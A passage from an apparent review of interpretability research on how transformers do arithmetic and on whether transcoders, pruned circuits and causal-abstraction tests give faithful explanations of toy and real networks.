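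They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the copied neurons are in layer 16 and above, and in the largest model a probe could usually read the finished answer from layer 19 onwards, so the copying may partly have supplied the failed run with the answer. The copying does establish that the upper layers express an answer in much the same way whatever the format of the question.

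### Why training on multiplication stalls

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined why transformers often get the middle digits of a product wrong, using networks small enough to analyze in detail. They trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, written with the last digit first. It got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer transformer did no better.

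Each digit of a product depends on a running total. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two factors. Then the total for column *k*, the digit one writes and the amount one carries are

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

For 47 × 56, the column totals from right to left are 42, 24 + 35 + 4 = 63, and 20 + 6 = 26, with a final carry of 2. The digits in the same order are therefore 2, 3, 6 and 2, which gives 2,632. In a product of two four-digit numbers, a middle digit depends on up to four products in its own column and, through the carry, on every column to its right.

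The network quickly learned the last two digits and the first one, then the third from the right. It never learned the other four. The loss stopped falling even though those four digits were the only remaining source of error. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time, the middle digits of the answer failed to respond to some of the digits they depend on. They conclude that training had settled on a partial solution that small changes to the weights could not improve. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports a similar order of learning when one factor has a single digit. In that case, the model learns the two end digits first because the last needs no carry and the first needs only a carry.

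In the University of Chicago comparison described earlier, the same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy when the researchers supplied written steps and gradually removed them. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48, 360 and their sum. At each stage, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps.

This network spreads the work over the positions of the text and prepares its partial products before it writes any of the answer. In the first layer, an attention head at a given position attends to one digit of each factor and stores their combination at that position. In the second layer, heads at the position where the network is about to write a digit attend to the positions that hold the pairs required for that digit. For example, the third digit from the right depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The first layer stores the pair a₂ and b₀ at the position of b₀. At the position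 of b₂, one first-layer head combines a₁ and b₁, and another combines a₀ and b₂.

An attention head stores a weighted average of two digit vectors. This average is enough to identify the pair, but an MLP still has to multiply the digits. Bai and colleagues inferred the circuit from attention patterns, probes for the running totals and the effects of changing input digits. They did not edit the stored pairs to check whether the answer changed as predicted, and they describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered.

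They tested their diagnosis in a different way, by repairing the training. They attached a linear readout to two heads in the second layer and penalised the network whenever the readout differed from the true running total:

L = L_answer + λ · (average squared error in ĉₖ)

With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer network got 99% of products right without seeing written-out intermediate steps. So the design already had enough capacity but had lacked a training signal for computing the totals. However, the loss itself supplies the intermediate values, and it is specific to multiplication. The resulting circuit was similar to the earlier one but not identical, and one of its heads attended to all the relevant digits at once.

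### Whether the layout is to blame

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replied that the distant dependencies come from writing the problem as a line of digits. Long multiplication on paper needs only neighbouring cells. Wei therefore arranged binary numbers as a grid in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* holds aᵢbⱼ. At each step, the values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where they add up, and any carry moves down one cell. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly, it multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits.

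The demonstration is impressive as an example of a systematic solution, but the comparison with Bai and colleagues' network is uneven. Wei's grid already contains every partial product, so the network only has to add, and it was trained on the correct result of each step. A carry may still have to cross the whole number, but it does so over thousands of steps instead of in one pass.

Wei gave the same grid to small transformers, which learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei's interpretation, that layout and architecture must suit each other, is reasonable, but it does little to weaken Bai and colleagues' explanation of why a *transformer* stalls on a line of digits.

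A smaller change in layout challenges that explanation more directly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes small Llama-style transformers trained to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. A network with 4.8 million parameters got 1% right when the digits were run together and 89% when they were separated by spaces. Ordinary training can therefore find the distant dependencies, at least in this format, so the general conclusion that it does not encourage them is too broad. It is less clear why the spaces help so much. Based on the circuit that Bai and colleagues found, the extra tokens may give the network more places to store partial products.

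The successful networks represent the carry into each column as an angle on a ring, at the position where they predict that column's digit. Patching showed that the networks use this representation. Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one.

### A failure to reason or another algorithm

Researchers still disagree about whether to call the way language models do arithmetic algorithmic or heuristic. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into these two camps, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes much the same division.

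Haiku's method is arguably an algorithm, because one can prove that it works. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an exact last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 determine the sum of any two two-digit numbers, whether or not the pair was in the training data. Like the method taught in schools, Haiku's relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums. Lookup features such as 6 + 9 are the kind of small fragment that subgraph matching predicts, but Haiku combines them with an estimate of size that is not in the textbook computation graph, and it also applies them to journal volumes.

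However, the method does not scale to longer numbers. The estimate must be within 5 however long the numbers are, so for a sum of around ten billion it must be accurate to one part in two billion, whereas column addition needs no more precision for long numbers than for short ones. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 does not help when the result is 15,158. Llama3-8B gets some sums wrong even below 1,000, and Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture.

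They add that their finding may not carry over to models that read numbers digit by digit. A model that receives 226 as one token has no columns to add unless it first splits the number into digits. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which writes its answer one digit at a time, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns that produce that carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The pressure on the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and the whole-number part, 1, is the carry. The hundreds digit is then 5 + 1 = 6, and the sum is 651.

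Qwen's activations varied smoothly with this quantity, and its mistakes clustered where the value was close to a whole number, where a small error would change the carry. This is rough estimation again, but here the model uses it to determine the carry in every column. The evidence comes mainly from the final layer and from probes, so it is better evidence of what the model represents than of how it computes it. If the account is right, the model applies a general rule with limited precision, so "heuristic" and "algorithm" both partly fit.

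A complete set of heuristics and an algorithm would give identical answers to two-digit sums, so only longer numbers and mistakes can distinguish them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J answered a sum with the wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in over 70% of cases. Failed carries did not explain this, since errors of −10 were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. A model that works out the last digit and the size of the answer separately would be off by 10 whenever it got only the size wrong, whereas gaps in a memorised table would not make that error especially likely.

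## Tests of attribution where the true computation is known

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is part of the transcoder used in place of Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs, and Haiku itself may do that step differently. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider the lookup table accurate in a sense but think it misses structure in the model. A model that stores numbers in a regular geometric arrangement might compute many sums with one operation, but a transcoder would split that operation into a separate feature for each pair of digits.

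Since Haiku's true procedure is unknown, researchers have also tried transcoders on small networks whose computation they wrote themselves.

### A memorized input that only the transcoder has

Two programs can sort every list correctly using different algorithms. Chris Olah of Anthropic uses this comparison to explain mechanistic faithfulness in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). A tool that only describes what an activation contains can be clumsy without misrepresenting the computation. But a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can produce the right output by a method the layer doesn't use.

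Olah's example is a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If xᵢ is −0.4, the two terms are 0 and 0.4. A transcoder trained on random lists recovered this method almost exactly, with a separate feature for each term.

Olah then replaced about 5% of the training inputs with one fixed list, p, which starts with 1, 1, 1 and continues with zeros. The network treats p like any other list. But the transcoder learned an additional feature, whose contribution to the output is

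p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature detects p and writes p. For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, p·x is 3 when the input is p, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes exactly the right answer. Anyone who took the transcoder as a description of the network would conclude that the network had memorized p.

Memorizing p lowers the transcoder's training loss because the loss penalizes active features. The general method needs three active features to handle p, while the memorized answer needs one. Olah found that the extra feature appeared when p was frequent enough and the penalty strong enough, as measured by the product of the two. Both conditions hold in practice, since transcoders are trained with such penalties on text that repeats many passages word for word.

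### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

The network and the transcoder give the same outputs on p but would give different outputs if p changed slightly. If the first number in p drops from 1 to 0.9, the network's first output drops to 0.9 and the next two stay at 1. The memorizing feature's activation drops to 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so a transcoder that used only this feature would lower all three outputs to 0.9.

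A layer's Jacobian records such reactions. It is a table showing how much each output changes for a small change in each input. For the first three numbers of p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorizing feature's has ones everywhere. Olah therefore tried adding a penalty for the difference:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take a great deal of computation, but comparing how the two layers respond to small random changes gives the same result on average. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorizing feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

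A transcoder can also pass this test without reproducing the true computation, by learning features that have large weights but are only barely active. These features add steep slopes while adding little activity. A perfect match may not be desirable either. Many researchers believe that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several shared neurons (superposition). If one active feature uses ten neurons, the Jacobian will contain one large effect from that feature and nine small ones from the neurons' other roles, which a good explanation should leave out. Olah presents the proposal as preliminary.

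Measurements on real models give cause for concern. In Anthropic's 18-layer test model, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that larger transcoders had Jacobians that matched the MLP's less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 in one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of it came from features that each copy a single MLP neuron, and the other features together reached only about 0.05.

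Because of superposition, the figure of 0.3 does not mean that 70% of the explanation is wrong. The copied neurons also matter to the model's accuracy, which fell from 94.3% to 30.6% in Llama-3.1-8B when Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of those involved in addition. The figure of 0.05 is more worrying, because features that don't match any single neuron are the main reason to train a transcoder instead of reading the neurons directly.

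### A two-step network with a one-step explanation

Olah points out that a transcoder that replaces one layer at a time can't stray far from the model's computation, because it must reproduce each layer's output in a single step. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, since a feature that reads from one layer can also write to later ones. Georg Lange and colleagues tested the effect of this freedom in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026).

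They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, and each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer needs both to produce a 1. The table follows one input through the network, and then the same input with d changed:

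| Value | a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 | a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| e | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 |
| f | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(−3) = 0 |
| g | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| h | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| i | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 |

The researchers trained a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and each reproduced the output of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoder recovered the two steps. Its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and activated only when the whole expression was true.

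The cross-layer transcoder replaced the two-step computation with a lookup table. It used only eight features, all in the first layer, and never activated a second-layer feature. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four detected a false XOR and cancelled the values that should be absent.

It's easy to write a simplified table of this kind. The feature

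ReLU((a − b − c + d)/2 − 1)

is 1 for the first input in the table above and 0 for the other 15. Three similar features cover the remaining true cases, and the sum of the four equals i for every input, with no use of e, f, g or h.

Cutting the connection between the original network's layers makes i always 0. The cut would not affect i if the network computed it directly from a, b, c and d, as the cross-layer transcoder does.

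### Why training favours the lookup table

The vectors that a feature writes to the various layers are its decoders. The usual sparsity penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoders joined into one long vector. If a feature has N decoders of length 1, the joined vector has length

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N

so a feature that writes to nine layers costs about 3. Nine separate features, each writing to one layer, cost 9. Some transcoders have a fixed limit on the number of active features instead, which makes extra decoders free. Either way, training rewards accurate outputs and few active features, and is indifferent to whether the steps in between survive.

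Flattening a long computation usually takes many more features, however. Four features are enough to list the true cases of the XOR network, but a similar network with 20 pairs of inputs would have 2²⁰, or about a million, true cases. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible in real models, which would make a transcoder more likely to learn the real steps. But the two-step questions that researchers most often study are short, and a table linking well-known American cities directly to their state capitals would need few entries.

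### Signs of collapse in real models

If cross-layer transcoders save on features by shifting computation to earlier layers, those layers should have unusually many active features. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small under otherwise matched conditions, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, the number of active features was similar across layers.

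They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts, including memorized passages, news and prompts they wrote. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution to the top answer built up steadily across layers. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled because they used existing transcoders trained by different teams. Early layers should also be somewhat more active in a cross-layer transcoder that works as intended, because it is meant to represent a feature once when several layers build it up together.

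Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case of collapse in their own graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. Merging is useful if the chain only strengthens one signal, but here the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph showed none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful if the interaction also happens in the model.

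Another test used a mechanism in GPT-2 Small that earlier research had partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", certain neurons raise the scores of years after 11 and lower those of earlier years, and they do the same for other starting years. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder found many relevant features, but some were much narrower than the neurons. One affected the scores only when the starting year was 11, and another only for years from 6 to 14. These narrow features look like entries in a table, although the neurons apply something closer to a rule.

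Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose the features from the graph for 1711 alone, which may have favoured features specific to that year. The feature for 11 was also active in ordinary text without an 11, so measuring its effects may have made it seem narrower than it is.

### The software licence

The two tools' results differ most strikingly on the MIT licence, a standard text included with much free software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. This prediction could come from memorization of the licence or from general patterns of English.

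Lange and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found two groups of features that combine to produce "sell". One promotes any form of the word, including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another verb in the same form. On this reading, the model relies heavily on general grammar to produce "sell", and its memory of the licence adds a correction.

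The cross-layer graph also contained a feature that promotes forms of "sell", but it connected mostly to features in the first two layers that identify individual words or are always active. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features, so the graph makes the computation look like plain memorization.

The researchers then tested whether the verb-list features are active on text other than the licence. The features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When they reversed the features' effect on the licence prompt, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence the researchers had made up, the same intervention moved the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

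This is good evidence that Gemma has a general representation of verb form that the cross-layer graph leaves out, but it doesn't show how much Gemma needs that representation to complete a text it has seen many times. Lange and colleagues say that nobody knows the true computation here. Gemma may look up the answer, in which case the cross-layer graph is right and the per-layer transcoders have added steps that contribute little to the answer.

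If an attribution graph looks like subgraph matching, the resemblance could therefore be an artifact of the tool. In both the XOR network and Olah's, the sparsity penalty made a general method look like memorization. This gives another reason to doubt the direct arrow from Dallas to Austin. The Texas features in that graph are more credible, because collapse would tend to hide such an intermediate step.

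### Whether the difference matters if all the outputs agree

One objection to the XOR result is that a single layer can compute the whole function, so a one-step explanation is good enough if its outputs are all correct. On this view, an unfaithful explanation does harm only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and the experiment should have included such inputs.

The simplified table above shows that the predictions can differ. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = −1 and d = 1. In the original network, e is ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 0 and h is 1, so i is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The table's feature gives ReLU((1 − 0 + 1 + 1)/2 − 1) = 0.5, and the other three give 0. Both methods are right on all 16 training inputs but differ on this one, which is outside the training set. The researchers' trained transcoder has different weights, so its error on this input could be larger or smaller.

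The researchers welcomed testing on new inputs but wanted more from an explanation than correct predictions. Two systems could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. An explanation that confused the two methods would be wrong about how each system works, even if it predicted their answers.

That matters little for predicting whether a model will cope with larger numbers. But matching outputs, even over every possible input, are not enough to show whether the model computed an intermediate value.

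The licence example shows only that one transcoder missed one feature. The sparsity penalty gives us a reason to expect that cross-layer transcoders will keep missing features of this kind, but we can't tell from it how often.

### Proposed tests and remedies

Lange and colleagues suggest looking first for layers where the transcoder has few or no active features although many of the model's neurons are active. A more decisive test is to interrupt what one layer passes to the next, as in the XOR network. The behaviour should survive if several layers are only adding to the same feature, and break if a later layer transforms what an earlier one computed. This is much harder to do cleanly in a large model, because the intermediate value shares its part of the residual stream with other information.

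Ameisen and colleagues also tested their stand-in as a whole by making the same changes in it and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature in the original model. The graphs are therefore a useful guide to which features affect which, but they are least reliable over the long chains that matter most for multi-step reasoning.

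Several remedies would change how the transcoder trains:

- Adding up the lengths of a feature's decoders separately would raise the cost of N decoders from √N to N. Lange and colleagues thought this the most promising, but in an informal trial on the Qwen 3 model it made little difference to how activity was distributed across layers.
- Letting each feature write only to the next few layers would prevent the longest jumps. With 80 layers and a limit of five, it would also cut the number of sets of decoders from over 3,000 to about 400. Shorter chains could still collapse.
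- Rewarding features that track the activity of real neurons would tie the transcoder more closely to the model's internal states.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose a different kind of replacement for the MLP. Each unit, when active, applies a whole linear transformation to its input, whereas a transcoder feature always writes in the same direction. One unit could therefore replace many lookup entries. At the same level of sparsity, the new replacement's Jacobian matched the MLP's substantially better than a transcoder's did, and the match was more stable as the replacement grew. However, the transformations are harder to interpret than features, and they make attribution graphs more unwieldy.

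Shabalin and Piotrowski found indirect support for the concern about cross-layer transcoders. In two public transcoders of this kind, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They describe this result as preliminary. A feature that correctly combined the work of several layers might also look unlike any single neuron, so we can't distinguish useful merging from collapse from the correlation alone.

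### Readable circuits that the model does not use

One way to avoid these problems is to train a model simple enough to read directly, without a stand-in. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, up to 999 in every 1,000. For each of 20 small tasks, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task while all other components were held at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability.

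One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and the complete model did fail on longer lists. Correctly predicting an error in the complete model is much stronger evidence for the circuit than the circuit's accuracy on the task.

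Some pruned circuits deserve less confidence than others. In a replication with models trained on simple English stories, weight-sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But pruning also found a circuit for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

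Pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the original model, because choosing what to delete is a form of training. Each deletion changes the remaining activations, and the search keeps whatever combination gives the required answer. In one pruned circuit for the pronoun task, an attention head gave equal weight to every word, although the same head picks out the name in the original model. The circuit worked only because the components it kept responded to names and hardly anything else. Other components also changed what they responded to, such as one that detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the original model.

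The clearest failure involved sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every example used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model still assigned the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits assigned it almost none, because they relied on the mismatch with the second name instead of the match with the first.

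These failures concern how the circuits were pruned. The replication set deleted components to zero, while the original work set them to their average, and this change made the circuits smaller and possibly less faithful. A stricter test would delete random subsets of the components outside a circuit, or subsets chosen to make it fail. A circuit that depends on one particular set of deletions would not pass. Attribution graphs may be less prone to this problem because researchers prune them by influence instead of searching for a combination that gives the right answer.

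## When several explanations fit the same network

A pruned circuit can give the right answers by a method the full model doesn't use, so a researcher who finds one good circuit should ask how many others would have passed the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) answered this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by testing every candidate in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a quantity that the data and assumptions determine uniquely. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no rival passes the same tests.

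### Every explanation of a tiny network

The networks computed logic functions. The main example computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways, which mirror how people study larger models:

- **Circuit first.** Delete parts of the network and keep every circuit that still computes XOR perfectly. Then look for logic gates that match the activations of its neurons.
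- **Algorithm first.** Write down a logic formula for XOR and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. A placement passes if copying those neurons' activations from one input into a run on another always changes the output as the formula predicts.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 valid readings each. For the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two formulas by hand and found 159 perfect placements.

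As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had just one circuit-based explanation, and fewer than 2% had just one way to map an algorithm onto the network. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

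The explanations disagree less than these totals suggest. With three neurons per layer, only 2.7 formulas on average passed the algorithm-first test, each in about three places.

### Two readings of the same neurons

One circuit in a second XOR network shows how two algorithms can pass the same test. Two neurons, here called P and Q, feed its output. The cut-offs that Méloux and colleagues list imply that their activations fall into three ranges:

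| Inputs | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 |
| Different | below 0.151 | above 0.987 |
| Both 1 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 |

A logic gate has only two values, so someone reading the circuit must choose a cut-off for each neuron. With cut-offs of 0.151 and 0.777, P means "the inputs are the same" and Q means "the inputs are not both 1". The output is then the opposite of P, and Q is irrelevant. With cut-offs of 0.397 and 0.987, P means "both inputs are 1" and Q means "the inputs differ". Now the output copies Q, and P is irrelevant. Both readings fit every activation and every answer.

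An intervention would distinguish the two readings. Suppose a researcher runs the circuit on 0 and 0, but copies in P's activation from a run on 0 and 1. The output should change from 0 to 1 under the reading in which it is the opposite of P, and stay at 0 under the other. The circuit-first test uses only activations that arise on ordinary inputs, so it includes no such swaps. It allowed 24 readings of this circuit, but these use only six sets of cut-offs. Readings that share a set differ only on combinations of values that ordinary inputs never produce.

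The algorithm-first test does use swaps, and four of 56 candidate formulas passed it on this network. Two of the four, "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not true that both are 1 or neither is", differ only in their labels. The other two compute XOR in the second layer and then combine it with a redundant check that at least one input is 1.

The success of the longer formulas is puzzling. In some of the listed placements, a short formula and a long one assign "at least one input is 1" to the same neuron. If a researcher runs the network on 0 and 0 but replaces that neuron's activation with its value on 0 and 1, the short formula predicts an output of 1. The long formula predicts 0, because it uses a separate neuron for "neither input is 1", which the replacement doesn't change. The network can't give both outputs, so at least one of these placements should have failed. Whichever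 formula passed would still fit the network in more than one place.

### Causal abstraction

The algorithm-first test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm is a correct description of a complicated system. It requires a map that translates the network's states into the algorithm's values. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

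τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ is the map between their states.

The running example is a task from animal psychology. A subject sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose a network sees a matching pair followed by a non-matching one and correctly answers no. A researcher then replaces the activations thought to represent the first comparison with those from an input whose first pair doesn't match. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should change to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

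Individual neurons rarely hold such values in trained networks. In an earlier study of this task, Geiger and others found no set of neurons that held the two comparisons, but they did find them after rotating a layer's activation space so that each new direction mixed many neurons. A rotation is a simple linear map, while the theory's definition allows any reversible map, no matter how complicated.

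### When the map can be anything

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions this freedom lets every algorithm that solves the task pass with a perfect score, which makes the test meaningless. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network solves the task, and that it has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order. It also assumes that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, and that every possible output can be reached from some activation at every layer.

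The proof relies on each input producing a distinct activation. A complicated enough map can use that activation to identify the input and label it with the values the algorithm would have computed. When a researcher swaps one of those values, the map can select an activation that the later layers happen to turn into the required answer. The network therefore only has to produce outputs, because the map contains the algorithm.

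Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a complicated map, an algorithm for this task scored 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the score with an eight-layer map was nearly 100% throughout training. With a linear map, the score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

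The choice of map can also change a conclusion about a trained network. On the picture-pair task, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the separate comparisons had become hard to isolate by then. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. Scores also rose when each variable could occupy more dimensions. Similarly, setting a circuit's deleted components to zero instead of their average can change which circuit looks best. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which map and kind of intervention produced it.

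### A circuit that skips a step

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if we can freely choose how to map physical states to program states, so many systems count as running a given program that the claim means little.

Their own example is a circuit that compares the first pair of pictures and, separately, works out the final answer from all four pictures in one step. It never compares the second pair, but a map can recover that comparison from the two values the circuit does compute. If the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. But to change only the first comparison, a researcher must also rewire the unit that computes the answer so that it depends only on the second pair, which adds a step the original circuit lacks.

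Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit implements the two-comparison algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map allows control over the outcome, but they deny that this explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, a child who really compares each pair and can tell up from down should also manage the task with arrows.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. A map trained on sentences with one set of names scored low when tested on sentences with another set. However, Geiger and colleagues go too far in suggesting that such maps could not be learned. On the picture-pair task, the complicated maps failed for only one of the three algorithms, which copies the first picture and does everything else in one step. The maps for the other two algorithms also worked on new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary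 held-out test would not have exposed them.

### Disagreement over shuffling networks

These problems have already led two teams to different conclusions about the same kind of network. The network has one hidden layer and learns to combine permutations, which are like shuffles of five cards. Given two of the 120 possible shuffles, it must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in succession.

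Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses representation theory, a branch of algebra that assigns each shuffle a matrix. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On their account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer c by

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

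The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it is largest when c is the right answer. For addition on a dial, the matrices are rotations, so this method generalizes adding angles. In the most closely studied network, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and removing the remaining variation did not increase the loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and concluded that the neurons track where individual cards go. Suppose the earlier shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position k, and the later shuffle moves the card in position m to position 1. One of their example neurons adds two numbers:

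| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when k and m are equal, which means the combined shuffle takes the card from position 5 to position 1. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of positions, and together they identify the shuffle. The neuron's ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs other neurons, such as one with the signs reversed, to distinguish negative sums from zero sums.

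This account predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network, even though it was trained with ReLU, because a neuron would then output zero only when the sum is zero. Across 128 networks, the replacement reduced average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The account also correctly predicts that accuracy stays at 100% when the signs of both numbers are reversed and falls to zero when only one is reversed.

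Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of multiplying 1s and −1s to track whether a shuffle is odd or even. They also explained the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. The trace of an ordinary permutation matrix is the number of cards that stay in place. A network that counts how many cards two shuffles send to the same position therefore produces scores that follow the trace, without multiplying any matrices. Both accounts fit the correlations, but the interventions supported the one based on positions.

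In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, which the matrices merely rearrange. For five cards, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. So the matrices and the card positions are partly two descriptions of the same mechanism.

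Wu and colleagues also set a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a program that uses the network's weights to guarantee a minimum accuracy in less time than running the network on every input. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Their unified explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Even the unified explanation may be incomplete for more than half of the networks.

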